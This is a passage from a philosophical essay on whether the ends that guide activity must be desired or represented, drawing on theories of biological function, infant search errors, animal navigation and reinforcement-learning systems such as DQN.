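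Functions of this kind can't identify the end of an activity, because they depend on which capacity we choose to analyse. Reaching flies is a function of a spider's walk if we analyse its capacity to catch them, but making the spider conspicuous is a function of the same walk if we analyse its capacity to attract hungry birds. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, object that the approach can't adequately separate functions from harmful or irrelevant effects. Carl Craver, who defends it, answers that background assumptions outside the theory settle which capacity matters. That is reasonable for a physiologist who has said what she is studying, but reaching the fly doesn't become the spider's end because the person judging its activity is interested in flies.

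Millikan (2021) thinks it is pointless to argue over which analysis of function is the correct one, and that both her proper functions and Cummins's functions seem useful in biology. If she is right, Cummins's method is still useful once we know that reaching the fly guides the walk, because we can use it to show how the spider's eyes, nerves and legs make the corrections possible.

### Goals and survival

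Christopher Boorse ties functions more closely to ends. On his account, a part has a function if it contributes to a goal of the system that contains it. A homing torpedo's rudder has the function of steering because steering contributes to hitting the ship. An organism's basic goals are survival and reproduction, and its organs have the function of contributing to them.

This may look circular, since it explains one kind of purpose by another. Cummins makes a similar objection to earlier theories. Suppose the vacuole's function is whatever it contributes to the functions of the whole protozoan. We then need to know what the protozoan's functions are, and if we explain those in the same way, we need a still larger system. The explanation either continues forever or stops at a function it leaves unexplained.

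Boorse avoids the regress by explaining the system's goal through its behaviour, using the kind of test that Rosenblueth and colleagues and Sommerhoff devised. His account is not circular, but it gives us no new way to find a goal. We must already know, perhaps from disturbing the spider, that it is after the fly before we can say what its leg movements contribute to. Any weakness in the behavioural test is also a weakness in his account. Mossio and colleagues cite Mark Bedau's objection that such tests don't distinguish goal-directed systems from physical systems that merely settle into equilibrium, which is the same problem that the marble in the bowl raised.

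John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed in 1987 that a trait has a function if it gives a creature a disposition that helps the creature survive. A hare's habit of freezing when a hawk passes has the function of hiding the hare if freezing makes the hare more likely to survive in its natural habitat. Freezing has this function even when the hawk sees the hare anyway. It would have had the function the first time any hare froze, and by the same reasoning the double's heart would have a function too.

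However, almost any effect would favour survival in some possible situation. Mossio and colleagues report Peter McLaughlin's objection that each trait would therefore have an indefinitely long list of functions, even if we consider only the creature's natural habitat. In an example from Cummins, adrenalin speeds up metabolism and so helps overweight people lose harmful fat, but their bodies don't secrete it for that purpose. The formula also fails when an activity is fatal. Some salmon die from reproducing, so spawning doesn't favour the survival of the fish that spawns.

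Rowland Stout's account is closer to the present question because it is about actions. As Butterfill explains it, Stout asks what an action of a given type is theoretically suited to bring about, regardless of what such actions have brought about in the past. Suppose nobody had ever given anyone flowers before Ashwin bought lilies for Sarah. His action would still be suited to cheering her up because she likes lilies, and her liking them could be his reason.

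Stout can therefore explain a new action without looking for earlier successes. But, as on Millikan's version, Ashwin's end comes from his own intention. Without that intention, suitability does not single out an end. Buying lilies is equally suited to emptying Ashwin's wallet and, if Sarah has hay fever, to making her sneeze. Suitability shows how a means fits an end we already know, so we can't use it to discover an end in a creature whose intentions are in doubt.

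### Markers and implicit goals

In a laboratory with no worms, a toad will approach a small rectangle that moves along its long axis. The toad succeeds if its end is to reach the rectangle, but it has made a mistake if its end is to get food. An account of ends based only on what the toad approaches can't distinguish success from error here.

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, address the problem for what they call survival goals, such as getting enough food, avoiding predators and fighting infection. They mention self-sacrifice as an exception. They begin with Ernest Nagel's version of the goal-contribution formula, on which an item's function presupposes that the system is directed to a goal that the function contributes to. They add that the system *acts* toward the goal, and that its action can be accurate or inaccurate, timely or late, effective or ineffective.

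On their account, a marker starts an action, not the object or event in the environment that calls for it. A marker is a physical thing that indicates that object or event. Blood platelets, which have no receptors for injuries, begin to form a clot when they meet repeats of three particular amino acids on collagen, a large protein that an injury exposes. Markers also end actions. A meal may take several hours to nourish the tissues, so an animal that ate until its tissues had enough would grossly overeat. A stretched stomach helps to stop the animal eating much sooner.

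Markers explain how a spider that stalks a bead could still be hunting flies. Similarly, Hill and colleagues say that an immune system that attacks the body's own cells still has the goal of destroying infectious agents, but has responded to a molecule it can't distinguish from a marker of infection.

But their definition of a marker starts with an object toward which the organism's behaviour is already directed, so it can't establish whether the toad is after worms or moving rectangles. What an animal learns may help settle such questions. The worm *C. elegans* approaches some harmful bacteria because they smell like food, but it can learn from experience to avoid that smell. If the smell were the end, we wouldn't expect the worm to start avoiding it just because of what happened after it got there. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since the harmful experience might have replaced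 one end with another.

Hill and colleagues also distinguish being goal-directed from having a goal. They want to describe goal-directed behaviour first and let later research determine whether anything like a belief or desire explains it. A similar distinction is between implicit and explicit goal-directedness. Behaviour is implicitly directed at an outcome if it converges on that outcome from different starting points and despite disturbances. It is explicitly directed at an outcome if the agent represents the outcome as its goal. A chicken that pecks accurately wherever the grain falls is implicitly directed at the grain, whether or not it represents the grain as its goal. A man who tries to build a perpetual motion machine has an explicit goal, but his behaviour doesn't converge on it.

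If an implicit end can guide an agent's activity, then an agent whose end is only implicit would be a counterexample to the claim that guidance requires full desire.

### Why failure should count as failure

Hill and colleagues call it a mistake when blood clots in an uninjured artery. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, asks what entitles anyone to use such language literally. The moon's gravity helps explain the tides, but nobody thinks its purpose is to cause them. Some lineages survive and others die out, and it is not obvious that the survivors have met any standard. Bauer quotes William James's remark that survival enters physiology only as "an hypothesis made by an onlooker about the future." Bauer does believe there are standards in nature, but he expects a real standard to affect what it governs.

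Organisational accounts try to find such a standard in how a living thing keeps itself going. Their argument has four steps:

1. A rock lasts if nothing disturbs it, but a living body needs a constant supply of energy to hold together.
2. The body uses some of this energy to build and repair the structures that channel it, such as membranes and blood vessels.
3. These structures depend on one another. The heart's muscle needs oxygen from the lungs, and the lungs need blood from the heart.
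4. By pumping blood, the heart therefore helps to maintain the body that maintains the heart.

Wayne Christensen and Mark Bickhard argued in 2002 that this dependence gives the heart its function. The liver, lungs and veins can go on working only if the heart pumps. The same reasoning can determine how fast the heart should pump. Barandiaran and Rama explain in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that what the body needs from each part varies with the state of the rest. For example, someone who hasn't breathed for two minutes needs to breathe faster than usual.

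Mossio and colleagues made this idea more precise by requiring closure and differentiation. Closure means that the part helps maintain an organisation that also maintains the part. Montévil and Mossio (2015) call the general capacity behind closure self-determination, in which a system's activity contributes to the conditions of its own existence. Differentiation means that the system has distinct parts that contribute in different ways. A candle flame maintains itself by melting and vaporising the wax that feeds it, but it has no organs that divide this work.

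Together, the two conditions explain why heart sounds are not a function of the heart. If we could silence the heart without affecting the circulation, the rest of the body would go on as before, but if the heart stopped pumping, the other organs would fail and its own muscle would die. On this account, that is a failure for the system itself, whatever an observer thinks, because the system's continued existence depends on the pumping. Wright's idea that a thing is there because of what it does thus applies within a single lifetime, since the heart muscle is alive today partly because the heart pumped yesterday.

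This partly meets Bauer's demand, since failing to pump has consequences for the heart itself. James could reply that it makes no difference to the matter in a dying heart whether the heart lives or dies. We can judge the desire requirement without settling this, because it concerns what guides an activity, not whether an organism ought to survive.

An activity's organisational function, like its selected-effect function, need not guide it. A child who runs about all day strengthens the bones and muscles that let her run, but she wouldn't stop if her bones were already strong enough.

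The account may also cover too much or too little. Justin Garson objects that closure occurs in simple systems that nobody would call living. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, warn that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, though the standards that govern their persistence have different origins. They reserve "goal-directedness" for maintenance that favours a system's continued viability. For agency, they also require the system to anticipate what is coming and adjust its interactions with its surroundings accordingly. On their view, a system can have a goal without being an agent, and such a system would not test whether agents must desire the ends that guide them.

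The account seems too narrow, because spawning doesn't maintain the salmon that spawns. In *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) respond by extending the organisation across generations, so that parents and offspring belong to one organisation that maintains itself through reproduction. Spawning then has a function because it helps maintain this larger organisation, rather than the individual fish. The fish might still guide its own way upstream, so the system that gives an activity its function need not be the agent that guides it.

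### Goals as temporary attractors

Barandiaran and Rama apply the organisational approach to behaviour, starting with habits. A habit shapes behaviour, and repeating the behaviour strengthens the habit. They say a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. But habits such as cooking, shopping and talking to friends come to depend on one another and form an organisation that an agent's behaviour can maintain or damage. This organisation depends on the body but has needs of its own.

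Barandiaran and Rama explain what a goal is using the idea of an attractor, a state toward which a system tends from a range of starting points. A ball on a surface with hills and valleys, for example, settles in a valley. If the surface is an elastic blanket, the ball also reshapes the blanket as it rolls, which changes where the ball can go next. They think of a goal as a valley of this kind. The goal constrains behaviour without being an earlier event that pushes it along. They add that the agent is not the passive ball, because the agent's own organisation helps to shape the blanket.

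Barandiaran and Rama treat goals as *transient* attractors, which form, guide behaviour for a while and give way to others, because a goal stops guiding an agent once the agent has reached it. A goal also can't simply be whatever state a system ends up in, because then no agent could fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. An attractor can guide behaviour even if nothing can reach it, so the account allows for missing goals such as a salmon's dried-up stream.

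They also place goals in a network of means and ends. A man at a party wants ginger ale in his favourite glass, so he needs both the drink and the glass. He looks for ginger ale in the fridge, the pantry and a shop before finding some in a café. Each place is an alternative means to the same end. If he had found none, he would have had to give up on ginger ale and look for another way to enjoy the party. The end at the top of the network is to maintain his whole organisation of habits.

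Behaviour must meet three requirements to have an end in this sense:

1. **Initiation.** The behaviour must begin to depend on the goal, though it may do so gradually. A man who comes across a fifty-euro note on a walk was not walking in order to find it, but he does bend down in order to pick it up.
2. **Adjustment on the way.** The agent must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method when something blocks the first.
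3. **Meaningful termination.** Success must lead on to something else, such as the next step toward a larger goal. After failure, the agent must try again in a way that is sensitive to the goal, try something different, or give up and turn to another goal that makes sense in light of its others.

It is enough that the agent's behaviour is organised so that it would respond in these ways if it met an obstacle or failed, even if neither ever happens. Barandiaran and Rama leave open whether to describe this organisation in terms of dispositions, representations or something else.

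The second requirement restates the familiar marks of plasticity and persistence. The third is useful because what happens *after* an activity can help to show what its end was. A marble that reaches the bottom of its bowl has nothing further to do, and a person who keeps checking a door that she knows is locked isn't responding to whether it is locked. If a spider reaches a bead and at once resumes its search, the bead probably wasn't what it was looking for.

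The third requirement, however, could force us to assume a desire in order to establish an end. Barandiaran and Rama say an agent that abandons a goal is left with a trace of frustration, anger, regret or even relief. If an activity had an end only when its agent was liable to such feelings, every agent with an end would already have much of what Sinhababu means by a desire. It is safer to rely on what the agent does next and treat its feelings as separate evidence.

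### The infant and the hidden toy

The main example is an error that Jean Piaget described in infants between about eight and twelve months old. An adult shows the infant a toy and hides it at place A, and the infant finds it. After at least three such trials, the adult hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. After a short delay, the infant searches at A again. The delay has to be about three seconds at eight months and about five at ten months. The more often an infant has searched at A, the more likely the error is.

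Barandiaran and Rama follow Esther Thelen and Linda Smith in explaining the error by the same processes that produce a successful reach. Earlier searches leave a motor memory of reaching to A, while seeing the toy hidden leaves a short-term memory of B. The two memories favor different reaches, and after the delay the motor memory has the stronger effect. Infants don't reliably make the mistake when they only have to look, and they do better if they search standing up after sitting for the earlier trials.

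One experiment separated repeating a movement from returning to a place. The infants went to their left in the A trials, and the experimenter then moved them to the other side of the table. They searched correctly at B because going left took them there, so their success is poor evidence that the toy's new location guided them.

Barandiaran and Rama go through their requirements one at a time:

- The infant meets the first by starting to search. Younger babies who can't get to either place have not begun the activity, so they neither succeed nor fail at it.
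- For the second, they cite an experiment in which infants changed direction when the thing they were heading for moved. They found no study that put obstacles in the way during the hidden-toy task itself, and rely on other research in which infants found alternative ways past slopes, cliffs and stairs.
- For the third, they point to what follows an unsuccessful search. Infants look more at other people immediately afterwards, which suggests that they expected to find the toy. They often repeat the error over several trials before they search correctly at B. Some become frustrated and give up.

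On this account, the infant's error is a failure to coordinate parts of its activity, such as looking toward B while crawling toward A. This is a failure because those parts have to work together for the infant to get the toy. We can identify it without comparing the search with what helped earlier infants leave descendants.

The evidence is enough to make getting the toy a better candidate for the end than reaching A. If reaching A were the end, finding A empty should make no difference. The strongest evidence would be seeing an infant find nothing at A and go straight on to B. But Barandiaran and Rama found hardly any published record of what infants do when they find A empty, and they rely on experimental psychologists who told them that some infants go straight on to B. Their case for the three requirements also combines studies of different infants doing different things.

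The example does little to help an opponent of the desire requirement. If the toy guides the infant's search, the infant probably wants the toy. Barandiaran and Rama suggest that the habit of going to A has its own goal of repeating itself, which the infant presumably doesn't desire. But the infant doesn't seem to adjust its search to preserve the habit. It may follow a practised movement without pursuing repetition as an end, like the man who absent-mindedly takes the road to his office.

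Barandiaran and Rama also distinguish behaviour with an end from intentional agency, which requires an ability to reshape one's own goals and priorities. They think the infant's search has an end even though the infant lacks full intentional control over it. Finding an undesired end in this task would therefore not by itself refute the narrower claim that an agent must desire the end of its intentional actions.

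### Harmful and pointless ends

A smoker who runs out of cigarettes at midnight walks to a shop, finds it closed and goes on to another. Getting cigarettes clearly guides her walk. But smoking harms her, so getting cigarettes can't be the walk's function under Bigelow and Pargetter's formula, or under an organisational account that covers only the upkeep of her body. Barandiaran and Rama's account fits the case better, since smoking may be part of the web of habits that her behaviour maintains. Selection accounts can also explain the walk if earlier trips strengthened the habit by getting her cigarettes.

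The table compares the accounts in four cases. Cummins's account would give a favourable answer in each case if we chose a suitable capacity to explain. Boorse's answer would depend on the goal that the agent's behaviour revealed.

| Activity and proposed end | Selection accounts | Bigelow and Pargetter | Organisational accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accidental double reaches for a glass of water in order to drink | No, because the double has no history | Yes, because drinking favours its survival | Yes, because drinking helps to maintain the body that reaches |
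| A salmon spawns and dies in order to produce young | Yes, because earlier spawning left descendants | No, because spawning shortens its life | Yes, but only if the organisation includes later generations |
| A smoker walks to a second shop in order to get cigarettes | Yes, if earlier successes strengthened the habit | No, because smoking harms her | Yes, if her web of habits counts as well as her body |
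| An infant searches at A in order to get the toy hidden at B | Yes, because earlier searches at A got the toy | Doubtful, because getting a toy may not favour survival | Yes, and searching in the wrong place is a failure of coordination |

The accounts differ most on the double and the salmon, specifically on whether the activity gets its function from the past, the individual's survival or a larger organisation. We can test what guides the double's hand by moving the glass, and what guides the salmon by blocking its way upstream, without first deciding which account is correct.

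Some activities have an end but serve no function that these accounts would recognise. Suppose a woman walking home counts the lampposts on her street, on a whim, and never does it again. When a van hides one, she steps aside to check, and when she loses count she goes back to the corner. Finding the total guides what she does, though it neither helps her survive nor continues a habit. Barandiaran and Rama might say that the counting helps maintain her whole organisation, but that connection is too loose to explain why finding the total is her end.

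A useless activity can therefore still have an end, so neither critics nor defenders of the desire requirement can rule out an end by showing that the activity is useless. The woman counting lampposts isn't a counterexample to the requirement, because while she is counting, she wants to know how many there are.

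## Deciding whether guidance needs a representation of the end

The woman who counts lampposts has the total in mind and also wants to know it, so we can't learn from her case whether guidance requires a representation of the end, a desire for it, or neither. If guidance requires a representation, a spider that can't represent reaching the fly isn't guided by that end, and so isn't a counterexample to the claim that guidance requires desire. Only agents like the chess player could then be counterexamples.

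### Representing an end without wanting it

A desert ant wanders back and forth in search of food, but when it finds some it runs almost straight home. As it walks, it keeps track of how far away its nest is and in which direction. If an experimenter picks it up just before it sets off for home and puts it down several metres away, it runs the course that would have taken it home from the old spot, then searches for the nest where that course ends. Some state of the ant is therefore a representation of the nest's position, because it stands for that position, can be wrong about it, and helps to steer the ant.

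The ant represents the nest throughout its outward journey, when it isn't trying to get home, so representing the nest isn't enough to make the nest its end. Once the ant has food, the same representation starts to guide it home. A desire to be home might explain the change, but finding food might also switch the ant from searching to returning, regardless of the value of being at the nest. The ant would then represent where it was going without having a full desire to get there.

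Okasha describes a general mechanism in which a system compares a representation of its goal with its actual state and changes that state to reduce the difference. Like the imagined bird that builds until its nest matches an inner picture, such a system could pursue its goal without valuing it.

### Mayr's program

Ernst Mayr held that an organism's evolved program contains the end along with the instructions for reaching it. In a closed program, as Okasha explains, the genes fix the instructions. An open program can also take in what the animal learns, and Mayr thought that most complex animal behaviour comes from open programs. He accepted that negative feedback often makes a process more precise, but he denied that it makes the process goal-directed. He thought the essential feature was a mechanism that starts the process under the program's direction.

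An organism can follow an inherited program without wanting the end. Mayr reserved "purposive" for animals that mentally represent a goal and act to attain it. A biologist quoted in Darwin-L's *Message Log 1:153* (1993) writes that an individual's purposive action, so far as it depends on the genetic code, is "no more nor less purposive" than what a programmed computer does. If inherited programs do guide animals toward ends, counterexamples to the claim that such guidance requires full desire should be common.

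However, a program can lead to an outcome without representing it. A visitor who follows the instructions "left at the church, then second right" may arrive at the station, even though the instructions don't mention it. Ernest Nagel also thought that Mayr's theory was too broad, because the knee-jerk reflex results from an inherited program and hardly anyone would call it goal-directed. Allowing for open programs doesn't answer Okasha's objection that genes react to their surroundings, because an open program still has to start the process.

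### One real kind

Okasha keeps Mayr's idea that the end is inside the system but replaces the program with a representation. He starts from the variety of processes that people call goal-directed, such as a salamander regrowing a leg, a salmon finding its stream and a woman writing an article. Learning how one of these works teaches us nothing about the others. Their outward behaviour doesn't unify them either, because the same behaviour can fit different goals, and people often pursue their goals less persistently than a salmon does. So if goal-directed processes form one real kind, they must have something internal in common. The most promising candidate is a state that represents the goal and helps to cause the process.

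Such a state need not belong to the whole person. Cognitive science already uses such representations to explain how parts of the brain work. Okasha adds that the proposal easily explains why deliberate human action belongs with the rest, because a conscious representation is one sort of representation. It also accounts for behavior directed at a missing goal, such as the salmon's dried-up stream. But he doesn't claim that it covers every case. For a tadpole's growth to qualify, something in its genome would have to represent the adult frog, and that idea is much more controversial than the idea that brain states represent the world.

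The conclusion is conditional, and we don't need it to judge a counterexample. Swimming, flying and walking depend on very different mechanisms, but we can still find out whether an animal is moving. Similarly, an end might guide some agents through a representation and others by different means. Saying that an agent represents its end also doesn't settle which of the rival descriptions of that end is correct. If a state of the spider's brain occurs whenever the spider sees a fly or a bead, we still have to decide whether that state represents flies or small dark things.

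Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) gives conditions for representations below the level of the person. Roughly, they are:

1. The system produces some outcome robustly, across a range of inputs and circumstances, and its doing so has a function, for instance because selection or learning favoured it.
2. Some of its inner states correlate with features of the world that matter to producing the outcome, or share a structure with them.
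3. The system produces the outcome by processing these states, and their relation to the world explains why it succeeds.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains why Shea holds that functions can arise from learning from feedback as well as from natural selection. Both processes help organisms bring about outcomes robustly, especially by using representations.

The desert ant plausibly meets all three conditions. But on Shea's account, we have to identify the outcome before we can say what the inner states represent, so a representation can't make the outcome an end. Instead, it helps explain how the system reaches that outcome. The inner states also need not represent the outcome itself. For example, a frog that turns toward a fly may represent the fly's direction without representing a future in which it has caught the fly.

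### Spiders and bacteria

Okasha reports Louise Barrett's argument, in *Beyond the Brain* (2011), that experiments show no planning in *Portia*, a jumping spider that takes long detours to its prey. The spider moves at each moment according to whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision, and following this simple rule happens to take it along the most direct route. It seems at first to represent where it is going because it looks over the terrain before it starts and keeps going when the prey is out of sight.

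The rule may explain how *Portia* chooses its route, but the spider could still have a representation of its prey. In the experiments with two ramps, the spider could no longer see the lure when it was on the ground and had to choose a ramp. It must have retained something from the earlier view, though perhaps only a direction to walk in. Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson later tested whether *Portia* retains more than this. In experiments published in 2017, they changed the number of prey while the spider was on a detour and couldn't see them. Spiders that had seen one prey animal and then found two behaved differently from spiders that found the same number as before. This is good evidence that *Portia* represents the prey, but weaker evidence that it represents *catching* the prey, which is what its hunting seems to be directed toward.

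Bacteria are a better case against representation. *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, then tumbles and swims off in a random direction. Its receptors respond to the current concentration of a chemical such as a sugar, while a slower chemical change inside the cell keeps a trace of the concentration a few seconds earlier. If the concentration is rising, the cell delays its next tumble.

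Suppose a bacterium swims at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds when they happen to go toward a source of sugar and 1 second when they go away from it. If it can move only in these two directions, one run each way takes it 30 micrometres forward and 20 back. Ignoring the time it spends tumbling, it gains 10 micrometres every 2.5 seconds, or 4 micrometres per second. It gets closer to the sugar without any state that represents where the sugar is, and if we move the source, it moves toward the new location.

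A defender of representation can reply that the trace inside the cell represents the recent sugar concentration. This seems reasonable, since the trace affects what the cell does and damage could make it inaccurate. But recording a past concentration is different from representing the place or concentration the cell is moving toward. The defender might add that the cell's end is only to have more sugar than a moment ago, so it can detect success by comparing the present with the past. On this view, the cell comes close to representing its end, but so would almost any system that responds to improvement. It seems more natural to say that the cell stays on course without representing its end. Whether the cell refutes the desire requirement then depends on whether we accept a bacterium as an agent.

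Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, cite a finding about mice that might extend this conclusion to animals with brains. As the mice worked through a task, some of their brain cells tracked how far they had progressed toward the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. The finding shows that an animal can represent progress in a way that applies to many goals, but it doesn't rule out that other cells represented the particular goal. A mouse that knew only that it was halfway would still need some way to work out which direction to go.

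### Skill and felt tension

A gallery visitor standing uncomfortably close to a large painting steps back until the discomfort goes and she can see it properly. She doesn't picture the right spot beforehand. Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, describes behaviour like this using Maurice Merleau-Ponty's idea of "maximal grip", the body's tendency to bring a situation closer to what the agent senses as the best arrangement. Dreyfus says, in a passage quoted in Rouse's *Coping with Intentionality*, that when we depart from this arrangement, our movement "relieves the 'tension' of the deviation".

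Dreyfus supports this with an account of how adults acquire skills. A learner driver follows rules, such as changing to second gear at ten miles an hour. With more experience, she goes by the sound of the engine, and then learns to choose a plan for each situation. Later, she simply sees that she is taking a bend too fast, but still has to decide what to do. An expert slows down without deciding to. Strong chess players can choose a move in five to ten seconds with no serious loss of quality, which leaves little time to compare alternatives. Dreyfus concludes that skill consists in dispositions to respond to situations, and that it requires no representations in the mind or the brain.

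Dreyfus convincingly describes what experts are aware of. But *Representation and deliberate action*, a reply to him, points out that what a representation is depends on the level at which someone claims to find it. The driver may have no rule or picture in mind while some state of her brain stands for the sharpness of the bend. Dreyfus tries to rule out such states by appealing to simulated neural networks, which learn to pair inputs with outputs without storing memories of particular cases. This doesn't show that the networks lack representations. Butlin describes a network that labels pictures, in which a certain pattern of activity occurs when the picture shows a panda and causes the network to answer "panda". On Dretske's theory, that pattern represents pandas.

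The felt tension may also be a representation, because it indicates that the gallery visitor is too close and can be inaccurate if she is wearing the wrong glasses. But it represents a departure from the best position, and she may have no separate representation of that position. Dreyfus could therefore be right that no representation of the *end* guides her.

It is harder to believe that guidance can do without a representation of the end when that end is far away. Rouse remarks that we can think about something in its absence, while someone who dribbles without a basketball is only pretending to dribble. But a chess player aims at a checkmate that is nowhere on the board for most of the game. When a position feels wrong to her, it is partly because of where it is leading, and even Dreyfus describes the expert as seeing how to achieve a goal. Cappuccio and Wheeler argue that Dreyfus's approach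 does not adequately account for the background of understanding against which skilled people act, partly because the approach avoids representation.

The gallery visitor is weak evidence against the desire requirement. She feels a discomfort that fades as she approaches the right distance from the painting. This discomfort resembles the responsive feeling that Sinhababu treats as a mark of desire. She may also want to see the painting better, even if she lacks a full desire to stand in that exact position.

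### Ends that depend on the observer

A third answer is that a goal belongs to our description of a system and not to the system itself. Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. We could predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits, from what its designers built it to do, or by asking what a player who wanted to win would do. Dennett called the last approach the intentional stance, and it is often the only practical one. As Okasha explains Dennett's view, there is no further question of whether behaviour *really* comes from beliefs and desires.

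The intentional stance makes the desire requirement trivial. We adopt the stance by treating a system as wanting certain outcomes, so we attribute the desire along with the goal. When we describe a spider this way as trying to reach a fly, we also describe it as wanting to reach the fly. That it has the desire follows only from how we chose to describe it.

Okasha makes the more limited suggestion that goal-directed processes may be alike only in how they seem to us. He offers this view, a form of projectivism, as the alternative if no shared inner representation turns up. A firefly's mating display and a tadpole's metamorphosis, for example, may both remind us of the work of a conscious agent. He points out that biologists generally use "function" as a technical term, but not "goal-directed". But even if he is right about why we group these processes together, it doesn't follow that each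 process depends on us, just as a dandelion can spread across a lawn whether or not gardeners count it as a weed.

We may choose to describe organisms as agents with goals, but some of Okasha's own examples show that the facts limit which descriptions work. An ant with a certain parasite climbs to the top of a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself there, where a sheep may eat it. The parasite needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. A biologist who treated everything the ant does as serving the ant's own survival and reproduction would misunderstand the climb.

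Two papers from 2025 argue for a stronger dependence on the observer. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) say that an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal and adapt its behaviour in pursuit of it. They offer a philosophical argument, not a proof, that we can't decide whether a system meets any of these conditions without commitments of our own, which they call a reference frame. For example, we might count a blind man's stick as part of him or as part of his surroundings. We might also say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to twenty degrees has the goal of doing so.

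Abel and colleagues' most interesting reason comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers try to infer from a system's behaviour what it is rewarded for. If every outcome has a reward of zero, every course of action earns the same total, so any behaviour is equally good. The assumption that nothing matters to the system therefore fits whatever it does. They say we need a further principle to prefer a more interesting goal, and they regard the choice of principle as arbitrary.

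Rajcic and Søgaard begin with MacDermott and colleagues' definition, on which behaviour is directed toward a goal to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming that the system pursues the goal as well as possible. They imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. Since no route is better than any other, its search looks the same as aimless wandering. They also ask how we could tell whether a mouse is after cheese, this piece of cheese, or something to stave off hunger. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a model fits a system, and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

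These premises show that behaviour in a single situation can fit many goals. Suppose a mouse turns left ten times in a T-shaped maze with cheese at the end of the left arm. It might be after the cheese, or it might just be going left. We then move the cheese to the right arm, and the mouse turns right in nine of ten more runs. If mice do what their end requires nine times in ten, this result is 9⁸, or about 43 million, times as likely if the mouse is after the cheese as it is if its end is just to go left. The result is also about forty times as likely if the mouse is after the cheese as it is if nothing matters to the mouse and it turns at random.

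The figure of nine in ten is an assumption, but the evidence favours the cheese over the left arm as the mouse's end as long as mice serve their ends more often than not. Abel and colleagues themselves say that behaviour underdetermines reward "without intervention", and moving the cheese is an intervention. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions: the observer must be able to see everything relevant and design new environments, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally and carry it over perfectly to those environments. Real mice don't meet this standard, but we can still rule out particular rival hypotheses about their goals, which is often all a judge needs.

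Some of the other choices in a reference frame only change which question we are asking. If one person asks what guides a spider and another asks what guides the spider together with its web, their different answers may both be right. Someone who counts only learning as adaptation will also describe the spider differently from someone who counts every change of direction. But once we have settled what guidance means, whether the spider turns when the fly moves doesn't depend on our choices.

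Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's internal weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They argue that systems can carry out the same task in so many ways that we shouldn't expect to read goals from their insides. This is a fair warning to anyone who hopes to find a representation of the end by inspecting a brain. But each network had still learned one of the two tasks, and giving it examples would presumably have shown which. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) draws a useful distinction between the form of a goal representation and its meaning. Two systems could represent the same goal in very different forms.

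Some vagueness remains. There may be no fact about whether a mouse is after cheese in general or this kind of cheese, if nothing it would ever do depends on the difference. Tugby, in *Teleology*, holds that directedness toward a goal is often a genuine and irreducible feature of the world. We can say that some descriptions of the mouse's end are wrong without accepting that view.

### Systems trained by reward

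Artificial systems make it easier to separate guidance from representation, because researchers can see how they work. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes simulated creatures that evolved to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 populations contained creatures that did this perfectly, some with only two internal elements between sensors and motors. In a similar task, a larger version with ten such elements carried only about 0.6 bits of information about the relevant features of its environment beyond what its sensors supplied. A system can therefore pursue an outcome successfully with very little representation.

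Albantakis doubts that catching small blocks is a goal for the creatures themselves, since the experimenter chose it as the rule for selection. She argues that a goal can matter to a system only if the system's parts affect one another so as to form an integrated whole. Only some of the successful creatures met this condition. Her argument depends on integrated information theory, a disputed theory of consciousness. It also concerns what matters *to* the creature, which is closer to the question of desire than of guidance.

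Butlin tries to distinguish systems with goals from those without by how they learn. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned from labelled pictures. After each answer it received the correct one, and its answer did not affect which picture came next. DQN, a system from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games, received only the screen image and changes in the score. Its actions affected what it saw next, so it had to learn which actions would lead to points later.

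DQN does this by estimating the value of each action in each situation, written *Q*(*s*, *a*). After an action, it corrects its estimate in the direction of

*R* + *γQ*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *R* is the immediate reward, *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and *γ* is a discount on later rewards. Suppose that opening a door earns no points but leads to a room where the best action is worth 100, and that *γ* is 0.9. If DQN's estimate for opening the door is 0, the correction is 0 + 0.9 × 100 − 0 = 90. It becomes more likely to open the door because of what opening it makes possible.

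For Butlin, this sensitivity to later effects is what makes a system an agent. A history of selection or learning can give a part a function without giving it goals, as with the heart. Butlin proposes that learning gives the *whole system* goals when it favours outputs for what they contribute over a series of interactions. A system trained by examples to copy everything DQN does would not be an agent on this account, because its learning was never sensitive to those contributions. Like the accidental double, the copy would pass the same behavioural tests but lack the required history.

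In 2022, Butlin argued that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because their outputs during training don't affect their later inputs. Developers now commonly also train models by reinforcement on long tasks, and his reason doesn't apply to those models. Any goals these models have will be difficult to identify, because the assumptions that would let us infer a goal from behaviour are unlikely to hold for them, according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

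Butlin's account doesn't require an agent to represent its end. For example, he counts a method called Monte Carlo control as sufficient for agency. It averages the total reward that has followed each action in each situation, and doesn't need to represent which situations those actions lead to. By contrast, a system called R-Max keeps one table of what each action leads to and another of how rewarding each situation is, and looks several steps ahead before it acts. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* attributes a stronger form of agency to systems that search ahead like this.

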